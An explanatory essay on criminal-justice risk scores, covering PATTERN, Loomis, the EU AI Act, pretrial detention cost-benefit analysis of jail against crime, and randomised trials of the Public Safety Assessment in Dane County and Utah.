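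In the federal system, the score matters after sentencing. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the government to classify federal prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk, which it does with a tool called PATTERN. Eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes, but normally only those in the minimum or low category can use the credits to leave prison early for home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. The cut-off between low and medium therefore matters most. A prisoner just above it who would not reoffend can complete the same programmes as one just below it and still be unable to use his credits to leave early.

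Congress named the four categories but left the Justice Department to decide where each one begins. The department released PATTERN in 2019 and revised its items in 2020. A later review found scoring errors, and in 2022 the department introduced a corrected version with new cut points. These revisions changed how long people spend in prison, and they were made without a judge, a lawyer for the prisoner or a vote. They are open to the objection that Reitz and Klingele raise against risk scores at parole.

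### What courts and statutes require

The leading American case on scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both in connection with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, the judge mentioned the rating, and Loomis got six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account.

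The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the score. They may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in the sentence. They may use it to divert low-risk people from prison, to judge whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set conditions of probation. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

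Like the Model Penal Code, the decision distinguishes between using a score to spare people and using it to punish them. Toolmakers make the same distinction. *Punishing Risk* (2018) reports that they explicitly warn that they did not design their instruments to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. But the Wisconsin rule is hard to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" cannot easily forget it, and the trial judge in Loomis's case only had to state that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The warnings to judges contain no figures, so a judge learns that the tool makes mistakes, but not how many or of which kind.

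The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Other systems that estimate the risk of reoffending for law enforcement count as high-risk. Their makers must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and state what it is, but the Act sets no minimum. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A simple points table like Virginia's may not count as AI under the Act.

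None of these laws sets an acceptable false positive or false negative rate. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* finds that American criminal justice as a whole lacks the detailed rules on criteria, peer review and judicial review that govern risk assessment in other fields. Kentucky, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Washington require judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, whatever the error rates of those assessments. Virginia's goal of 25 percent comes closest to a numerical standard among the sentencing laws described here, but it is a quota for diversion and could be met by choosing defendants at random.

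## Pretrial detention: when both errors are grave

A judge who decides whether to hold a defendant until trial works early and quickly, as screening officials do. In Utah, judges make the first decision from paper files alone, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). A file contains the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge looks up and sometimes a risk score. Yet the decision can jail the defendant, as a sentence can, before any court has convicted him of the offence.

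The rule that sentencing needs few false positives and screening few missed cases supports both a high and a low cut-off for pretrial detention. Courts that use a high cut-off release most of the people who will commit a violent crime before trial, while a low one leads them to jail many people who would have harmed nobody. Those people cannot get back the weeks they lost, even if a later hearing frees them.

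Bail reform has made it harder to avoid choosing how much risk justifies detention. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson describes the reformers' main goal as basing detention on a defendant's risk instead of ability to pay. By her count, at least ten states and forty counties had changed their pretrial rules or were changing them in 2018.

### What the Supreme Court allows

Bail in the United States was originally meant to ensure that defendants returned to court. Preventing crime became a second purpose only gradually, and it remained contentious until *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors wanted to hold Anthony Salerno, an alleged gangster, as a danger to the public. A federal appeals court ruled that a prediction of danger could not justify detaining an adult charged with a crime, but the Supreme Court reversed. It treated the detention as regulation rather than punishment, and allowed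 it where the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. Mayson's *Detention by Any Other Name* (2020) stresses that, under the same doctrine, pretrial liberty is the norm and detention must be a "carefully limited exception".

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) accept the Court's test as stated and ask what it would require in practice. They derive two principles from the law. The first is that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. The second is that the state may not count a detainee's suffering less because he probably deserves it, since it may not punish people before trial. They do not claim that this is the best possible law. They found no statute or court ruling that attached a numerical probability to a defined period of time.

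Their reading is generous to the state in that it requires only that detention do at least as much good as harm. A "carefully limited" exception might require it to do much more good than harm.

Some critics reject weighing the two errors against each other. Baughman (2024), in *Taming Dangerousness*, argues that the debate about danger has led judges to treat detention as the default and to forget a constitutional right to pretrial liberty. She also denies that liberty and public safety conflict at this stage. Her argument concerns judges' starting point, and a judge who accepts it still has to decide which defendants are exceptions.

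### Comparing jail with crime

To weigh the two harms, Stevenson and Mayson needed a common unit. Economists usually convert such harms into money by asking people how much they would pay to avoid them, but the answers depend on income, since a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same burglary. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare jail directly with being a victim of crime, a method they call relative harm valuation.

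Stevenson described how the online survey worked on a podcast, UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim, so that both experiences were fresh in their minds. They then chose between two bad options, such as a month in jail and a burglary. Anyone who preferred jail had to consider a longer term, such as a year. Finally, respondents stated how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime. They answered for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

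Stevenson always asked respondents about themselves, because she feared that if she asked about sending "George" to jail to spare "Maria" a burglary, people would assume that George had done something wrong and would discount his suffering.

The table shows the median answers, with the number of offences that a month in jail must prevent to break even.

| Offence | Jail time that is equally bad | Offences a month in jail must prevent |
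|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious (aggravated) assault | 1 month | 1 |

The answers varied little by race, gender or social class.

### Forty people for one violent offence

Stevenson and Mayson compared these answers with a 2010 validation of COMPAS. In its highest risk group, 2.5 percent of people were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. To prevent one such offence, a court would have to hold 1/0.025 = 40 people for a month each. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, the court would do as much harm as 40 serious assaults to prevent one violent offence.

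The H/(eD) rule gives the same result. It sets the cut-off at the harm of the measure divided by the harm it can prevent. Here the month in jail and the assault do equal harm, so the cut-off is 100 percent even if jail prevents every offence. A court could detain only someone certain to commit a serious assault within the month. For burglary, the defendant would have to be expected to commit 30 in that time.

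A shorter detention can be justified at a lower risk. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson suggest that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50 percent chance of committing a serious assault in those two weeks. This assumes that two weeks in jail does half as much harm as a month. If the first days do the most harm, because that is when people lose jobs, the cut-off for short detentions should be higher.

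A longer forecast makes the risk look more alarming but does not strengthen the state's case for detention. In Broward County, about 47 percent of the people in COMPAS's high-risk category for violence reoffended violently within two years, under a broad definition. Detaining them all for those two years would mean 24 months in jail per person, or about 51 months for each violent reoffender stopped. The relevant quantity is the risk per month of detention, about 2 percent for this group.

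The COMPAS figure probably understates the danger, because it leaves out offences that led to no arrest and defendants whom judges had detained. But even if police caught only half of offenders, a court would have to hold 20 people to prevent one offence.

### Whether the survey can carry the argument

People may be bad at imagining jail. Stevenson and Mayson answer that nearly a third of their respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that another third had similar experience of crime. Both groups gave almost the same median answers as the whole sample. That helps, although visiting a relative in jail is not the same as being locked up. The better reply is that even if people exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, so that a month was only a tenth as bad as an assault, detaining the top COMPAS group would still do four times as much harm as it prevented.

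The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. A respondent who has just considered a month in jail may settle on a figure near a month. For burglary and robbery, this would have pushed the answers up and made jail look less harmful than respondents felt it was. For assault, where the median was exactly a month, the direction of any such effect is unclear.

Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed the same method and got similar results when they asked whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crimes. Courts generally limit punitive damages in civil cases to ten times the compensation for the harm, and Bambauer and Roth found that criminal sentences routinely exceed that ratio. Unlike Stevenson and Mayson, they found a marked difference between the sexes, with women more willing to suffer a physical attack than to go to prison. This difference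 matters if courts are to use a single exchange rate for everyone.

**Harm to other people.** The survey covers only the victim and the detainee. *Choosing Freedom*, a joint essay by both teams in Inquest, acknowledges that the survey does not measure wider effects on the community. For example, an assault can make a whole street feel unsafe.

Stevenson and Mayson reply that detention has similar wider costs, and that the harms to the victim and the detainee "swamp all the others". They did not measure this, but other work supports the first claim. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, lists five costs of detention as lost freedom, wrongful convictions, later consequences for the defendant, effects on other people and the expense of running jails. Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms*, a research review for an advocacy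 group, concludes that even one day in jail makes defendants more likely to offend and to miss court. If that is right, detention prevents less crime than the arithmetic above assumes. For community harm to justify detaining the top COMPAS group, the wider harm of one assault would have to exceed the wider harm of 40 detentions by 39 times the harm to the victim.

*Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence because Stevenson and Mayson did not expect their questions to work for these crimes. They say nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. They suggest that a court could still apply the method by assuming how much worse these crimes are than the ones they asked about.

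The omission matters. Suppose that a murder is as bad as 40 years in jail. Philadelphia's murder forecast flagged 2,340 people on probation or parole, of whom 147 were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Detaining all 2,340 for those two years would take away 4,680 years of liberty. Preventing 147 murders would avoid harm equal to 5,880 years in jail, so detention would prevent more harm than it caused. That would no longer be true if a third of the charges were for attempts that did no more harm than a serious assault. The forecast also covered convicted people, not defendants awaiting trial, and 40 years is a guess. Still, the conclusion that detention is almost never justified is much less secure for murder than for assault or robbery.

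Courts also have evidence that no score uses. Prosecutors accused Salerno of directing serious crimes, and a defendant who has threatened a witness may pose a far higher risk than his age and record suggest. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the facts of a case may sometimes show that a defendant is dangerous enough to justify detention.

Many people would object that a defendant and a victim are not morally equal. Stevenson and Mayson think the most likely reason courts detain so many people is that they give less weight to harm to defendants, without saying so. They suggest that some people think a defendant has forfeited his claim to liberty, and that others picture victims as white and wealthy and defendants as poor and Black or brown. In their view, courts may also assume that time in jail does a defendant little harm, because they will subtract it from his sentence.

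The last assumption fails for anyone who is never sentenced. Ferzan points out in *The Trouble with Time Served* that defendants who are acquitted or have their cases dismissed get nothing for the time they spent in jail.

The idea that a defendant bears some responsibility for the danger is harder to dismiss. Stevenson and Mayson admit that it can seem unjust to give him the same weight as a person he has credibly threatened, but they can't reconcile giving him less weight with the presumption of innocence, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

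The size of the discount can be calculated, however. The table shows the risk at which a month's detention prevents as much harm as it causes, for different weights on the defendant's suffering.

| Weight of the defendant's suffering, compared with the victim's | Monthly risk of serious assault needed | People held for each assault prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 1 |
| One half | 50% | 2 |
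| One tenth | 10% | 10 |
| One fortieth | 2.5% | 40 |

A judge who detains everyone in the top COMPAS group to prevent violence is acting as if a defendant's suffering matters at most one-fortieth as much as a victim's. Even someone who believes that accused people deserve less concern than victims could find that ratio indefensible.

### Asking about other people's liberty

A different kind of survey produced results that look more favourable to detention. In an experiment published in 2023, 575 Americans read a short description of a case and chose a cost ratio for a risk assessment. The researchers randomly varied the stage of the criminal process and the seriousness of the offence. Respondents generally preferred a ratio that allowed more false positives than misses, though fewer false positives than existing tools allow. The seriousness of the offence and respondents' skill with numbers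 both affected their choices.

These respondents thought a missed reoffender was worse than a false positive, whereas Stevenson and Mayson's respondents thought a month in jail was as bad as a serious assault. The two groups answered different questions. In the experiment, the people wrongly flagged and the victims of the missed reoffenders were all strangers, so respondents could give less weight to the accused, as Stevenson feared they would. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents had to imagine being jailed and being assaulted themselves.

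Stevenson and Mayson also named a crime and a length of time, whereas the term "false positive" does not specify how long the person stays in jail. Respondents who imagined one night would reasonably accept more false positives than those who imagined three months. Choosing a ratio is also more abstract than choosing a number of days, which may be why skill with numbers made a difference.

The same person could prefer an assault to more than a month in jail and still be willing to jail ten harmless strangers for a month each to prevent one assault. That person would value a stranger's liberty at about a tenth of his own. Under *Salerno*, as Stevenson and Mayson read it, a court may not apply that discount, so the first-person question fits the law of pretrial detention better. The experiment is a better guide to what voters will tolerate.

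The two surveys are closer on current practice than they first appear. A cut-off of 2.5 percent implies that a missed reoffender is 39 times as bad as a false positive. The estimates Chouldechova cited range from 2.6 to somewhat more than 15 times, and a ratio of 15 gives a cut-off of about 6 percent. If the experiment's respondents wanted fewer false positives than tools built on such ratios produce, they too would refuse to detain the top COMPAS group for a month to prevent violence.

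Judges have to use some threshold, even if nobody surveys them about it. In their 2003 study of judges' thresholds for managing the risk of violence, John Monahan and Eric Silver observed that clinicians' judgements had always contained such a threshold and that statistical prediction only made it obvious. A psychiatrist can call a man dangerous without saying whether that means a risk of 5 percent or 50 percent.

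### How the Public Safety Assessment sets its cut-offs

The designers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) left the choice of thresholds to local officials. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the tool, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. San Francisco carried out 8,134 assessments in 2025 (Superior Court of California, 2026).

The tool's nine factors are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history and charges. It ignores race and sex. From these it produces three results:

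- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date;
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest;
- a flag that is either on or off for an elevated risk of violence.

The calculation is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction designs its own Decision Making Framework to turn the results into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes one as a coloured grid with the two six-point scores along its sides. Green cells recommend release on the defendant's own recognizance, which requires a promise to return but no payment. The colours then run through levels of monitoring, electronic tags and home detention to red for the most restrictive. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders together choose what goes in each cell, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

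The grid therefore contains several cut-offs, one between each pair of neighbouring conditions. This is better than a choice between jail and freedom because a court can compare jail with the next most restrictive option. If an electronic tag would prevent half of the offences that jail would, choosing jail over the tag prevents only the other half, so the risk needed to justify jail doubles if the tag does little harm.

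The framework incorporates local values, state law and available resources, but it doesn't require officials to state the cost ratio that each boundary implies. Two counties could give the same defendant opposite recommendations, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

The score can also favour release in cases a judge finds difficult. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man accused of throwing his fiancée to the floor, punching her and taking her phone when she called for help. He had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 cash bail. The commissioner, the official who runs these hearings, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which recommended release without payment.

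### The trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of the PSA also took place in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, prosecutor and defence lawyer saw the PSA in a random half of the hearings. The commissioner could require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", for which the defendant pays nothing.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data, found that the risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. There were tentative signs that it led the judge to avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for some women and to be stricter with men rated as risky.

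Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

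The score had no detectable effect on the other outcomes. When the commissioner had the score, police arrested 28 percent of defendants for a new offence before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent when he didn't. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after bail. The rest would behave the same either way, so even a perfect forecast could have prevented little. This finding applies only to bail, since a defendant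 who pays goes free, whereas detention prevents more crime while it lasts.

In a further analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to examine whether the county would do better to follow the score automatically. They counted a false positive whenever a defendant who would have behaved well without bail had to pay it. They could not observe how defendants who had to pay bail would have behaved without it, so they calculated the range within which the true difference must lie.

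The score's recommendations alone would have produced more false positives than the judge did, and roughly as many misses. For violent arrests, the judge was clearly better if a miss was at most about 2.9 times as bad as a false positive. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if a false positive was at least 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Outside those ranges, the data could not show which was better. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any weighting, from a miss being 100 times as bad as a false positive to the reverse.

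When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, it was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now far behind the best systems, but a stronger model would still have only those few facts to work with. The researchers also looked for the cases in which a judge should see the PSA. It helped only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, and showing it just in those cases reduced wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

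Dane County announced that from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report, it would provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). In February 2026, it announced that outside experts would spend 12 months helping it review its pretrial system (Dane County, 2026).

### The trial in Utah

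The same research group ran a larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Imai and colleagues published figures from it in June 2026. As in Dane County, whether the judge saw the PSA was random. The table combines the published counts from both trials and treats any decision without cash bail as release.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
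|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge releases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

The tool recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both places, even though each had its own framework. This was harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than those in Utah. Whether a score leads to more or less bail therefore depends heavily on how judges decided before they had it.

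In Utah, showing judges the score raised the share of defendants released without bail by about five percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Rearrests within two years rose from about 16.3 to 17.1 percent, which could be chance. Releasing five more defendants in every 100 without bail, with perhaps one more rearrest, looks attractive if bail would otherwise lead to long detention, and less so if most defendants would pay and go home the same day. Even with the score, Utah judges required bail in about 72 percent of the cases where the tool recommended release.

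As in Dane County, these figures do not show how often either the judges or the tool were right. Imai and colleagues also argue that risk is the wrong thing to rank people by. They divide defendants into four groups, according to whether police would rearrest them with and without bail:

| Group | Rearrested if released without bail | Rearrested if the judge requires bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
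| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Bail prevents crime only in the preventable group. A risk score cannot identify that group, because it estimates only what would happen without bail. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would also take into account what would happen with bail, but they have not built one for courts to use. To build one, researchers would have to estimate how each kind of defendant responds to bail, and only about one defendant in 20 in Dane County was in the preventable group.
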